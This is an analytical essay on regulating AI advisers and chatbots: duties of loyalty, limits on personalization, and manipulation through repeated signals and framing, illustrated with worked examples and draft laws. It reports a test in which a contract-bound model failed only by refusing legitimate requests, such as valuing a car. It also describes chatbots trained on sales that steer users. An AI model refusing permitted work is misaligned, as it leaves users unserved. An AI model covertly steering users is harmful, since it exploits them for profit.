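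*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is a model text that three advocacy groups wrote for lawmakers to adapt. It would forbid a company to imply that its chatbot's output is equivalent to that of a licensed professional or a certified financial fiduciary. It would also make companies liable for injuries their chatbots cause, even if they had taken all reasonable care. Overpaying for a mortgage might not count as an injury, since US product liability law usually excludes purely financial losses.

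The text contains no duty of loyalty, but one of its advertising rules might have a similar effect. It defines an advertisement as any statement that promotes a product and that the company displays in exchange for something of value, and it bans using a person's chats to decide which product to advertise to her. A chatbot has to use the chat to recommend a product in conversation, so a court could read the rule as a ban on paid recommendations, although a company could still favor products it owns.

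Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced a federal version of the model bill on 9 July 2026, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Celebrates House Introduction of the People-First Chatbot Act* (2026). Legislators in seven states had already introduced the model text. The federal bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

These rules have very different effects in the product example, even if regulators enforce them perfectly and users know the adviser's motives:

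| Rule | Share who buy | Average user's gain |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser must disclose its conflicts | 60% | 0 |
| The adviser may not pose as a professional | 60% | 0 |
| The adviser may not give advice | 0% | 0 |
| The adviser must be loyal | 30% | 0.3 |

A ban on advice removes good recommendations along with bad ones. A ban on impersonation protects people who would trust a false credential, but it does not change the adviser's aims. It could also make a duty of loyalty harder to establish, because Marks's test depends partly on how a chatbot presents itself. A company that has removed every hint of professional status can argue that it never invited users to trust the chatbot as they would a professional.

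### Writing loyalty into the system

Companies could also accept such a duty voluntarily. In April 2026, Greenwood surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and found that none included duties of loyalty and that most of the risk of relying on an answer fell on the user. But firms that sell software to lawyers often agree to act as the lawyer's confidential agent, because lawyers need this to keep client communications privileged. Consumer chatbot companies are therefore making a commercial choice when they leave such duties out, and companies that build agents on their models could promise users more than they do.

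Greenwood wrote a sample contract of this kind and tested whether a language model would follow it. The contract sets out duties such as acting on the user's requests, staying within the user's authorization and disclosing conflicts. A second file lists the user's spending limits and approved sellers. Greenwood put both into the instructions of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and gave it 47 scenarios, 40 about consumers and 7 about businesses. Automatic checks looked for specific behavior, and a larger model judged each response as a whole.

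The model passed 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all 7 business ones. All seven failures were refusals of legitimate requests. For instance, when asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, it replied that its authority covered only transactions with certain sellers. If a loyal adviser in the product example refused to help the same share of users, the average gain would fall from 0.30 to about 0.25.

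The results provide much less evidence about loyalty under pressure, because only three scenarios involved a conflict of interest that the automatic check could assess. The model passed all three, but one pass was generous, because its answer to a request for a television left out the adviser's links to sellers, which the ideal answer would have disclosed. Greenwood acknowledges that the tests don't cover long conversations, attempts to manipulate the agent, or whether incentives from training could override the contract. The last omission matters most here, because a company could leave the loyal instructions in place while rewarding its model for sales during training.

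*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) proposes building loyalty into how a conversational AI behaves. When the company has a conflict of interest, the system should disclose it, the company should eliminate it, or the system should decline to answer. For example, a chatbot whose owner takes money from payday lenders would have to mention this when someone asks about small-business loans. The paper doesn't test this design principle. Only eliminating the conflict reliably leads to good advice, because disclosure preserves the incentive to steer users, and declining helps only if the user can get better advice elsewhere.

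Some AI companies have made narrower promises. When OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised that ads would not influence answers and would be labeled and shown separately. The following month, Anthropic said that it would keep Claude free of ads and that advertisers would not influence Claude's responses. If a company keeps such a promise, its advertising income gives it no reason to recommend the wrong product. The promise has some legal force because the FTC can act against deceptive claims, and it has already acted against several companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. But a company can withdraw a promise when its finances change, and a promise about advertisers need not cover the fees a company earns on purchases or how it promotes its own products.

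### Wishes and welfare

A duty to serve the user's interest has to specify what the adviser should do when she wants something that may be bad for her. Suppose a user in the product example would gain 3 from a suitable purchase, instead of the typical user's 1, and still lose 1 from an unsuitable one. Buying without advice is then worth 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2 to her. An adviser that assumed the typical user's gains and losses would tell her not to buy, which would be wrong by her own standards.

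Erickson argues that a fiduciary chatbot should act as an adviser, not as a moral authority. It could tell an adult about vaping products and warn her of the risks, but refuse to help with seriously harmful or illegal acts. The line would depend on how severe and likely the harm is, whether it is immediate or builds up slowly, and whether it affects other people.

Warner's draft makes this harder because it forbids an agent from causing foreseeable harm and from going against the user's directions. If a user tells the agent to buy cigarettes, obeying risks a violation, and the user can't waive the protection. The safest course for the company is to have the agent refuse, but refusal was already the main failure in Greenwood's tests.

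If an AI adviser has more freedom to judge a user's welfare, the company behind it could abuse that freedom. For example, a company that wanted to sell an expensive insurance policy could claim that the user underestimates her risks. A sensible default would be for the adviser to follow the user's stated aims once she has the relevant facts, and to depart from them only when the company doesn't profit from doing so.

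### Which company owes the duty

Several companies may contribute to one recommendation, as when a bank's website uses a software firm's chatbot that runs on an AI developer's model. Marks would place the duty on the deployer, because it put the system in front of the user. The New York bill also covers the operator and exempts developers that only license their technology. Genasci Smith and colleagues would cover both developers and deployers, and Winters and colleagues would cover anyone who creates or distributes a chatbot. Under Warner's draft, a person who runs her own agent would count as its provider and owe the duties to herself.

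A duty of loyalty that binds only deployers may not be enough. Suppose a developer trains its model to favor certain products and earns $50 on each sale, while the deployer faces a 10% chance of a $600 penalty for each unsuitable sale. The expected penalty of $60 exceeds the commission, but the deployer pays it, so steering remains profitable for the developer. The deployer has a reason to switch models only if it notices the steering. A duty on both would cover whichever company earns the money and controls the recommendation. Deployers could also demand compensation from developers by contract, though a small firm would have little bargaining power against a large AI company.

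### Intent

A model trained on completed sales can steer users without any disloyalty in the usual sense of someone choosing to put their own interest first. Marks explains that Ian Ayres and Balkin describe AI systems as "risky agents without intentions" and argue that the law should judge them by objective standards. Warner's draft similarly requires the care of an ordinarily prudent person. The amended New York bill adds the word "knowingly" but treats every operator as knowing that a chatbot can't lawfully practice a profession.

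An objective standard still has to distinguish disloyalty from honest error, because even a loyal adviser sometimes recommends the wrong mortgage. Checking which lender the errors favor can help. Suppose two lenders offer the better loan equally often, but only one pays the chatbot's operator. If an impartial chatbot recommended the worse loan to 100 users, about 50 of those errors should favor each lender. If 80 favor the lender that pays, a court could reasonably find a breach without deciding what the model intended.

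## Limits on personalization

A loyal adviser uses what it knows about a user to find the product that suits her, but one whose goal is sales can use the same knowledge to work out how little evidence will persuade her to buy. A badly aimed limit on personalization stops advisers from steering users, but also from matching them with the right products.

### Collecting, inferring and tailoring

A rule can limit the data an adviser collects or keeps, such as past purchases and earlier conversations. New York's limits on chatbot memory for minors are an example. A rule can also limit what the adviser infers from its data, for instance that a user is short of money or rarely complains. Or it can limit how much the adviser varies its messages between users.

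Limits on collection are probably the easiest to check, but they also block information that advisers need to help users. In the product example, the adviser has to know something about a user to tell whether the product suits her. If a rule kept the adviser from learning that information, nobody would buy.

Limits on inference are hard to apply to a language model. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which AI systems inferred personal attributes from Facebook likes, social media posts and the pictures people had liked. A model trained on completed sales might respond to a certain way of writing with a more insistent recommendation, without ever producing a statement such as "this user is impatient", so a regulator would have no recorded inference to find.

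A limit on tailoring requires the adviser to use the same rule for everyone when deciding what to tell them, but does not restrict its data about users. The adviser could still tell suited and unsuited users different things, but it could not make its recommendations less reliable for people who are easier to persuade.

### Easy and demanding users

Suppose half of users are easy to persuade and, as in the original example, buy once they are 50% confident the product suits them. The other half are demanding, since they lose 3 instead of 1 from an unsuitable purchase, perhaps because they can't afford a replacement. They buy only once they are 75% confident, when the expected gain (0.75 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.25 × 3). The product suits 30% of each group.

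An adviser that can tell the groups apart uses a different scheme for each. It sells to 60% of easy users with recommendations that are right half the time, and to 40% of demanding users with recommendations that are right 75% of the time. In total, 50% of users buy, and neither group gains anything on average.

If the adviser must use one scheme for everyone, recommendations that are right half the time persuade only the easy users and sell to 30% of all users. Recommendations that are right 75% of the time persuade both groups and sell to 40%, so the adviser chooses the more reliable scheme. Easy users, who would have bought on weaker evidence, now gain 0.2 on average, while demanding users still gain nothing.

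Easy users thus benefit from a ban on tailoring only if the adviser still wants to sell to demanding users. If a share d of users are demanding, a scheme aimed only at easy users sells to 0.6(1 − d) of all users, and one that also works on demanding users sells to 0.4. The adviser therefore sells more by aiming only at easy users when fewer than a third of users are demanding. With 20% demanding users, for example, a ban on tailoring cuts sales from 56% to 48%, and nobody gains.

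The adviser can also look for a substitute for the banned information. Suppose it may not use a user's record of past purchases but may respond to how she phrases her question, which identifies her type correctly 70% of the time. Only 30% of users who sound easy are demanding, so the adviser stops trying to sell to the demanding ones in that group and gives the whole group recommendations that are right half the time. It serves users who sound demanding as before. Total sales rise only from 40% to 41%, but the average gain of easy users falls from 0.2 to 0.06. A clue that was right no more than two-thirds of the time would not have changed the adviser's scheme.

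| Rule | Share who buy | Easy users' average gain | Demanding users' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailoring allowed | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Adviser may not learn whom the product suits | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| One scheme for everyone | 40% | 0.2 | 0 |
| One scheme, but a 70% accurate clue remains | 41% | 0.06 | 0 |
| Each recommendation right with probability 0.75 | 40% | 0.2 | 0 |

The table assumes that half of users are demanding. Its last row shows that an accuracy floor on each recommendation can have the same effect as a ban on tailoring. The floor is also more robust, because it protects easy users no matter how few users are demanding, and better clues about who is easy don't help the adviser get around it. But a ban has the advantage that the regulator doesn't have to decide how accurate a recommendation should be.

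### Asking users about themselves

An adviser that is not allowed to observe users' habits could ask them how sure they need to be before acting. *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2017) studies whether asking helps. In its model, each receiver knows her own type r and chooses whether to act. Acting is worth ω − r to her, where ω is the state she is uncertain about. The sender can use one signal scheme for everyone, or ask each receiver for her type and choose a scheme based on her answer.

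A sender can produce exactly the same outcomes with or without asking the receiver her type, so the sender gains nothing by asking. The proof assumes that the receiver has only two actions, that payoffs change linearly with the state, and that her type is independent of the state.

The product example meets these conditions if demanding users are as likely as easy ones to be suited to the product. Suppose the adviser asks each user how sure she needs to be and plans to use its tailored schemes. If an easy user answers honestly, her recommendation is right half the time and she gains nothing. If she claims to be demanding, it is right 75% of the time and she gains 0.2 on average. Every easy user therefore claims to be demanding, and the adviser's sales return to 40%.

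The adviser could try to make lying less attractive by giving worse service to people who say they are demanding. For example, out of every 100 such users, it could recommend the product to only 15 of the 30 it suits and to 5 it doesn't suit. An easy user who lies then gains only 0.1. The adviser can offer easy users the same gain for telling the truth by selling to 30 suited and 20 unsuited users in every 100 who say they are easy. It then sells to 50% of easy users and 20% of demanding ones, or 35% overall, which is worse for the adviser than using one scheme for everyone.

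The general proof starts from the same temptation to lie. Each answer gives the receiver a particular scheme, and the value of following it falls linearly as r rises. She picks the answer with the highest value, so her expected gain, plotted against r, is the upper edge of a set of straight lines, which is a convex curve. The curve must also fall between her gains with no information and with full information. Kolotilin and colleagues show that a single scheme for everyone can produce any such curve, and that the curve determines what the sender earns.

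The result applies to menus as well as questions. A company that offered a "quick pick" mode and a "careful comparison" mode would gain nothing over offering a single mode if users knew how reliable each one was. Data that users can't misreport, such as their past purchases, does help the adviser, so a limit on using that data can constrain the adviser even if it can still ask questions.

Real users may not be so careful about what they reveal. Someone who tells a chatbot that she needs a laptop by tomorrow has shown that she will accept weaker evidence, probably without realising that this could affect the advice. If users answer honestly, asking them is as useful to the adviser as observing them. The theorem also fails when users choose among more than two actions. In a supplement, Kolotilin and colleagues show that an adviser who asks can then generally achieve outcomes that no single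 scheme can. A user choosing among several laptops has a reason to describe her needs truthfully, since a false answer could get her the wrong one.

### What the adviser loses by knowing less

Under a strict rule, the adviser might not even know what mix of users it was serving. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion*, calculate how much this ignorance can reduce a sender's chance of getting a receiver to accept an offer. They subtract the probability of acceptance that the ignorant sender achieves from the probability that a fully informed sender could achieve. They then look for the signal scheme that minimizes the largest possible difference.

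If the sender knows only that receivers prefer higher quality, this loss is never more than 1/e, or about 37 percentage points, however many levels of quality there are. Let μ be the prior probability of the highest quality. The smallest loss the sender can guarantee is then

1/e if μ ≤ 1/e, and −μ ln μ if μ > 1/e

In the product example, μ is 0.3, so the guaranteed limit is exactly 1/e, or about 37 percentage points. For a product that suits 80% of users, the limit falls to about 18 points.

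To reach this limit, the adviser randomly varies how selective its recommendations are and lets users see how selective each one is. In the product example, the adviser sometimes recommends the product to everyone and sometimes only to the 37% of users it suits best. A user buys if the recommendation she gets is selective enough for her.

The limit is reached exactly for some groups of users. Suppose the confidence that users need before buying is spread evenly from 0 to about 82%. An adviser that knew each user's requirement would sell to 74% of them, while one that knew only the overall spread would sell to 37%, so a ban on using personal data would halve sales.

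Even a loss capped at 37 points can be most of the adviser's sales. The scheme with this guarantee would sell to only 3% of the demanding users in the earlier example, compared with 40% for a fully informed adviser. Babichenko and colleagues prove that no scheme can guarantee a fixed fraction of a fully informed adviser's sales. An adviser that at least knows the mix of users can often do much better, as when it sold to 40% of both groups with a single scheme.

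A sender that doesn't know which outcomes the receiver prefers can lose almost everything. With n possible states, it risks a loss of at least 1 − 2/√n whatever it does. For a laptop with 10,000 possible combinations of features, this is 98 percentage points.

To see the reasoning behind this bound, suppose about 100 of the combinations matter a great deal to a particular user. One is so good that she would accept a large risk of mild disappointment to get it, and the other 99 are unacceptable. All the combinations outside these 100 are slightly worse than buying nothing. An adviser that knew her tastes could tell her only that the laptop was not one of the 99, and she would nearly always buy it. An adviser that didn't know her tastes could hardly ever rule out the 99 without also ruling out the very good one.

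Personal data should therefore matter less to an adviser selling loans, where nearly everyone wants a lower cost, than to one recommending holidays or clothes, where tastes differ. But users also gain the most in those markets from an adviser that understands their tastes, so a rule that hides those tastes can leave both the user and the adviser worse off.

### When consent rules help

Privacy laws often require companies to get consent before they collect personal data. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) examines how such rules affect users when a seller can mention only one of a product's two attributes. The seller picks one at random unless it has personal data, in which case it shows each user the attribute she will like better. For example, a ski resort advertises family activities to parents and parties to younger people.

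Suppose each of the two attributes is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10 to a given user, and she has an alternative worth 12. If the seller picks at random which attribute to show her, she expects the other to be worth 5, so she buys when the one she sees is worth at least 7. That happens 30% of the time, and her average gain over the alternative is 0.45.

Now suppose the seller shows her the better attribute, and she knows it. Hoffmann and colleagues call such a user wary. She infers that the hidden attribute is worth less than the one she sees, and on average half as much, so she buys only when the attribute she sees is worth at least 8. This happens 36% of the time, and her average gain rises to 0.56. Tailoring helps her because she can now use the attribute she sees to estimate the hidden one. Hoffmann and colleagues show that wary users benefit from tailoring for many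 common distributions of tastes.

An unwary user thinks the seller picked the attribute at random. She still buys when it scores 7 or above, which now happens 51% of the time. Her average gain stays at 0.45 because the extra good purchases offset the extra bad ones. With other distributions, tailoring can leave her better or worse off.

A consent rule can backfire when competition is weak. If the alternative is worth only 6, a seller that picks its message at random sells to 90% of users. If it secretly tailored the message while users expected a random one, it could sell to 99%. Users therefore assume that it does tailor the message, and only 84% buy. The seller would like to promise not to use personal data, but users couldn't check whether it kept the promise.

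A consent rule makes the promise credible, because users can see whether the seller asks for their data. The seller stops asking and sells to 90% again. Users' average gain falls from 4.32 to 4.05, because they no longer see the attribute that matters most to them. With enough competing sellers, this doesn't happen, because each user probably has a very good alternative, and a seller can beat it only by showing her what she will like best.

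Tailoring does more harm when sellers also personalize prices. Hoffmann and colleagues assume that sellers can tell how much a user values each offer, so she pays the difference in value between her best and second-best options. The table shows the average value a user gets after payment in the same numerical example, with uniform prices set to zero.

| Sellers | Prices | Users | Random attribute | Tailored attribute |
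|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, with an alternative worth 12 | Same for everyone | Wary | 12.45 | 12.56 |
| One, with an alternative worth 12 | Personalized | Unwary | 12.00 | 11.64 |
| Two | Same for everyone | Wary or unwary | 11.67 | 12.00 |
| Two | Personalized | Wary | 8.33 | 8.00 |
| Two | Personalized | Unwary | 8.33 | 9.33 |
| Three | Personalized | Wary | 10.00 | 10.29 |

A single seller can charge an unwary user for value the product doesn't have. For example, a user has an alternative worth 12. If she sees an attribute worth 9, she thinks the product is worth 14, so she gives up the alternative and pays 2 for the product. The product is actually worth 13.5 on average, so she ends up 0.5 worse off on average than if she had kept the alternative.

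Two evenly matched sellers protect an unwary user because she overestimates both offers. If one shows her an attribute worth 9 and the other shows her an attribute worth 7, she chooses the same product as a wary user would. She also pays less for it, because she sees a gap of 2 between the offers and pays 2, while a wary user estimates the gap at 3 and pays 3. This protection fails if competition is lopsided, for instance if she overestimates one offer more than the other.

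Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that consent rules help when competition is weak or lopsided, users are unwary and firms can set personalized prices. Their detailed results add a case with wary users, who are also worse off when two sellers personalize prices. They also suggest a narrower remedy of restricting personalized prices but letting sellers choose which facts to show. In the table, tailoring never hurts users when everyone pays the same price.

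Requiring consent may not protect unwary users, who most need to refuse. They don't know that the data will change what they see, so they may agree without thinking about it. A ban would protect them more reliably.

It is also unclear how much competition an AI adviser faces. Many companies may sell laptops, but a user who consults only one chatbot hears about all of them from the same source. If that chatbot favors one seller, her situation is closer to a market with a single seller than the number of companies would imply.

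The model explains why tailoring can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. In Hoffmann and colleagues' paper, a seller uses personal data to choose which true fact to show a user, and the user keeps part of the benefit. In the example with easy and demanding users, the adviser makes its recommendation to each user as unreliable as it can without losing the sale, so the user gets no benefit even when prices are fixed. A chatbot that has detailed data about a user can tailor in both ways in the same conversation.

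### Experiments with personalized arguments

Early evidence suggested that personal data made AI much more persuasive. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies with 1,788 participants in total, in which messages that ChatGPT had tailored to the reader's psychological profile had more influence than untailored messages.

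Salvi and colleagues tested personalization in live debates. They recruited 900 people and had each debate a social or political question for ten minutes with either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers measured how far participants moved toward the opponent's side on a five-point scale, using debates between two people in which the opponent had no personal data as the baseline.

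| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

Only GPT-4 with personal data was clearly more persuasive than a human, but showing that the data made the difference requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The original article reported a significant difference between the two (P = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected a calculation error in that comparison (*Author Correction*). The estimated advantage with personal data is 48.7%, but the interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07), so the experiment can't establish that personalization helped.

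A much larger study found a small effect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They tried three kinds of personalization:

- They put the participant's initial view, and her explanation of it, in the model's instructions.
- They trained models on conversations that came with personal details.
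- They used a separate model with access to those details to choose the most persuasive reply.

On average, personalization moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point. Other changes mattered much more:

| Change to the AI | Extra opinion change, in points |
|---|---|
| Personalization | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
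| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.32 |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply, leading companies' models | 0.63 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.50 |

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change the participant's mind. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made an open model small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

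The number of claims again seemed to explain much of the difference. Across the kinds of instruction Hackenburg and colleagues tried, each extra factual claim was associated with another 0.30 points of opinion change. The whole effect of personalization was therefore about as large as the difference associated with one or two more claims. A rule that limited personal data but not the number of claims would have removed little of the persuasion in this study.

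The length of the replies may help explain why the two studies' results differ. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. With so little space, the choice of argument matters, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' model. An AI that can make 25 claims in one conversation can include arguments for many kinds of people, so information about the user helps it less. This is only a guess, since neither study varied length and personalization together. If it is right, personalization matters most in short formats such as notifications and spoken advice.

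Hackenburg and colleagues' small figure also leaves out some adaptation to the user. Even without personal data, the chatbot could respond to everything the participant wrote during the conversation. The model that chose the most persuasive reply took the conversation so far into account, so part of its effect may have come from adapting to the participant. Conversations were also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message, although length as well as adaptation could explain this. A ban on stored profiles would not affect any adaptation within a conversation.

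Neither experiment gave the AI a long history with the participant. An assistant that has helped someone for a year may have a record of her budget, her worries and which of its past recommendations she followed. That record is much richer than six demographic facts or one written explanation, and it is closer to the data that would show whether she was easy or demanding.

The experiments also gave the AI a different task from the adviser's. The AI tried to move every participant as far as possible, and the data could help only by suggesting better arguments. It had no reason to find out how weak the evidence could be before a particular user stopped buying. The small effect is therefore good evidence against strong claims about personalized political arguments, but little can be inferred from it about personalized sales advice.

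### What European rules restrict

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits personalization mainly by restricting how companies collect and use personal data. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as economic situation, health, preferences or behavior. A company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to process personal data, and it may collect only what it needs for a stated purpose. People can object at any time to the use of their data for direct marketing, including profiling for that purpose.

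Article 22 of the GDPR sets stricter rules for fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. According to *Digital Regulation*, from the law firm Osborne Clarke, the specific duty to tell people about automated decision-making applies only to these decisions. A loan refusal could qualify, but a laptop recommendation probably would not, since the user still decides whether to buy it.

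The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, restricts some uses of personal data. Online platforms may not show anyone advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. They also may not show profiled advertisements to users whom they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. Platforms that recommend content must explain the main parameters that determine what users see. Very large platforms and search engines, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer a recommendation option that doesn't rely on profiling.

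These rules fit chatbots poorly. The act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public, but a chatbot usually answers one person in private. A chatbot that searches the web might count as a search engine, but the bans on profiled advertising cover only platforms. Even where the bans apply, an adviser could tailor its advice to whether a user needs 50% or 75% confidence before buying, because that is not sensitive data like her health or religion.

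The option without profiling is closer to what the example requires. But users have to choose it, and those who don't suspect steering have little reason to. It would also be less effective in a conversation, because the user supplies new information with every message.

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a broader law, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It responds to a political mandate to deal with online profiling, among other practices, especially where companies exploit consumers' vulnerabilities. The European Parliament and the Council still have to take positions on the proposal, which would apply 12 months after it entered into force.

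The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains the two articles on personalization. Article 12 would extend the Digital Services Act's bans on profiled advertising to traders in general, so a company whose chatbot isn't a platform would no longer be exempt. Article 13 would ban personalized prices based on profiling when they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. The Commission could fine traders up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for widespread violations across the EU.

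The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment was a wider ban on personalized advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities in general. Article 12 leaves this out, so an adviser could still work out that an adult was tired, anxious or in a hurry and advertise to her accordingly, as long as it didn't use sensitive data or break another rule.

The proposal also gives companies a reason not to find out whether a consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Both articles depend partly on what the company knows about the consumer, and neither requires it to process more data to find out. This avoids forcing companies to investigate consumers, but a model trained on sales could learn to charge vulnerable people more without labelling them as vulnerable, and the company could then argue that it didn't know. A rule based on the pattern of prices or recommendations would not have this gap.

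In the example with easy and demanding users, neither article would stop the adviser from tailoring the reliability of its recommendations if the users were adults, everyone paid the same price and the adviser used no sensitive data. Sales would stay at 50%, and neither group would gain anything. Hoffmann and colleagues' results give more support to the article on prices, but show the greatest danger for users who don't realise that firms are using their data. These users can include adults whom no company would classify as vulnerable.

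Early reactions to the proposal were mixed. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, see significant advances but leave open whether the proposal can provide a high level of protection on AI agents and personalized prices. Dachwitz (2026), in *Eine verpasste Chance* ("A missed opportunity"), objects that the proposal leaves consumers unprotected against online tracking and the trade in personal data. This gap matters for AI advisers because data from outside the conversation can reveal habits that users would never have mentioned and can't disguise by giving false answers.

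## Bans on manipulation and rules on how advice is framed

The 60% limit on sales in the product example assumes that users interpret every recommendation correctly. Real users make predictable mistakes, and an adviser that exploits these mistakes can sell more and leave users worse off than with no advice. Bans on manipulation and rules on framing target this extra influence.

### Counting the same evidence more than once

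Someone who reads three favourable articles about a laptop may not notice that all three rely on the same test. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, model a receiver who knows how reliable each signal is but treats all the signals as independent, as people did in several experiments they cite. If m signals would separately lead her to the beliefs μ₁ to μₘ, and her prior is p, her final belief in each state ω is proportional to

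μ₁(ω) × … × μₘ(ω) / p(ω)^(m−1)

Suppose a compatibility test gives the correct result for 60% of suited users and 60% of unsuited ones. Out of 100 users, 18 suited and 28 unsuited ones pass, so a user who passes has a 39% chance of being suited to the product, which is too low for them to buy it. The adviser then presents the pass three times, as a test result, an expert's opinion and a reviewer's verdict, although the expert and the reviewer relied on the same test. The formula gives 0.391³/0.3² = 0.67 for "suits" and 0.609³/0.7² = 0.46 for "doesn't suit", so the user's confidence rises to 59%. All 46 users who passed now buy, and the average user loses 0.10. If the adviser had presented the pass only twice, their confidence would have been 49%, and they would not have bought.

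An adviser that can choose the test does even better. If every suited user and a fraction x of unsuited users pass, and the adviser shows each pass m times, those who pass buy if xᵐ is at most 3/7. With three copies, x can be as high as 0.75 and 83% of all users buy, and with ten copies, 94% buy.

A rule that each recommendation must be right at least half the time doesn't help users who reason correctly. In this example, it would cut sales back to 60% and eliminate the average loss, because the rule depends on how many buyers the product actually suits. A regulator that instead surveyed users about their confidence would repeat the users' mistake.

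Repetition only strengthens a belief in the direction the evidence already points. But Levy and colleagues prove that a sender with enough signals can almost always lead the receiver to whatever belief it wants, even the opposite of the truth. Suppose a product suits half of users, and the adviser wants to sell it only to the other half, perhaps because they will pay for repairs. The adviser has ten tests, each right 60% of the time, and can choose which tests go wrong together. For a third of suited users, all ten results are favourable, and for the other two-thirds, exactly four are.

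Each test still gives a favourable result for 60% of suited users, as it should, so an auditor who checked the tests one at a time would find nothing wrong. But a user who thinks the tests are independent expects about six favourable results if the product suits her. When she sees only four, her confidence that it suits her falls to 31%. The adviser does the reverse for unsuited users, and so misleads two-thirds of all users, compared with one-third if it had a single test.

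Levy and colleagues describe this as a worst case because the receiver suspects no correlation and the number of signals is unlimited. An AI that can make dozens of claims in a conversation comes closer to unlimited signals than a human adviser does.

### Explaining facts the user already knows

An adviser can also change a decision without providing new evidence. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) describes a sender who offers an interpretation of facts the receiver already has. The receiver adopts this interpretation if, given her prior, it makes those facts more likely than her own interpretation does.

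Their main example is an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor thinks one unknown success rate θ applies to all five and at first considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. She estimates a 57% chance that the next startup will succeed, which is correct in the example. The entrepreneur tells her that things changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups count. That raises her estimate to 80%.

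She accepts this story because it fits the record better. Under her own view, the probability of that exact record is

∫₀¹ (1 − θ)² θ³ dθ = 1/60

If the success rate changed after the second startup, it is

∫₀¹ (1 − θ)² dθ × ∫₀¹ θ³ dθ = 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12

The false story makes the record five times as likely, because the entrepreneur chose it after seeing the record. An adviser could likewise choose a story to fit the reviews of a laptop that has two bad early ones and three good recent ones. Requiring the adviser to show every review wouldn't help, because the user has already seen them all.

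The sender can't make the receiver believe just anything. The better a story fits what she already believes, the less surprising it makes the facts and the less it changes her mind. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of a basketball player who makes one free throw. Nobody will conclude from this that he is the next LeBron James, because such players are extremely rare and made free throws are common.

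More data can make the problem worse, since a long, erratic record offers more points at which something might have changed. Hearing the correct interpretation from someone else may not help either, because if the facts are largely random, the truth explains them poorly and a false story can fit them better. This weakens the case for second opinions as a remedy. Competing persuaders also tend to offer stories that fit so well that the receiver hardly changes her mind. In the product example, a user who stays at her prior of 30% buys nothing, so she avoids bad purchases but also misses the good ones.

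In their *Online Appendix*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam split the effect of persuasion on the receiver into two parts. The information component is what she would gain by switching from her own interpretation to the true one. The framing component is what she would then gain or lose by switching to the sender's. If her own interpretation was correct, as the investor's was, the information component is zero and persuasion can only hurt her.

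In the model, receivers don't come up with their own explanations or take into account that the sender can choose a story after seeing the facts. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that their main results still hold if receivers are more sceptical of biased senders.

### Choosing the frame

Dütting and colleagues add framing to the standard persuasion model. The sender first chooses a frame, such as a slogan, that does not depend on the facts. The frame gives the receiver a prior, which may be wrong. The sender then uses a signaling scheme, as in the standard model, and the receiver correctly applies Bayes's rule to that prior.

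In the product example, suppose a frame makes users think the product suits a share p of them, when it really suits 30%. The adviser can then recommend it to a fraction p/(1 − p) of unsuited users before people stop buying, so everyone buys once p reaches one half.

| Users' mistake | Share who buy | Average user's gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0 |
| Count three copies of a signal as independent | 83% | −0.23 |
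| Count ten copies of a signal as independent | 94% | −0.34 |
| A frame raises their prior to 40% | 77% | −0.17 |
| A frame raises their prior to 50% | 100% | −0.40 |

A regulator could require the adviser to state what share of similar users the product suits. If users adopted that figure as their prior, sales would return to 60% and the average gain to zero.

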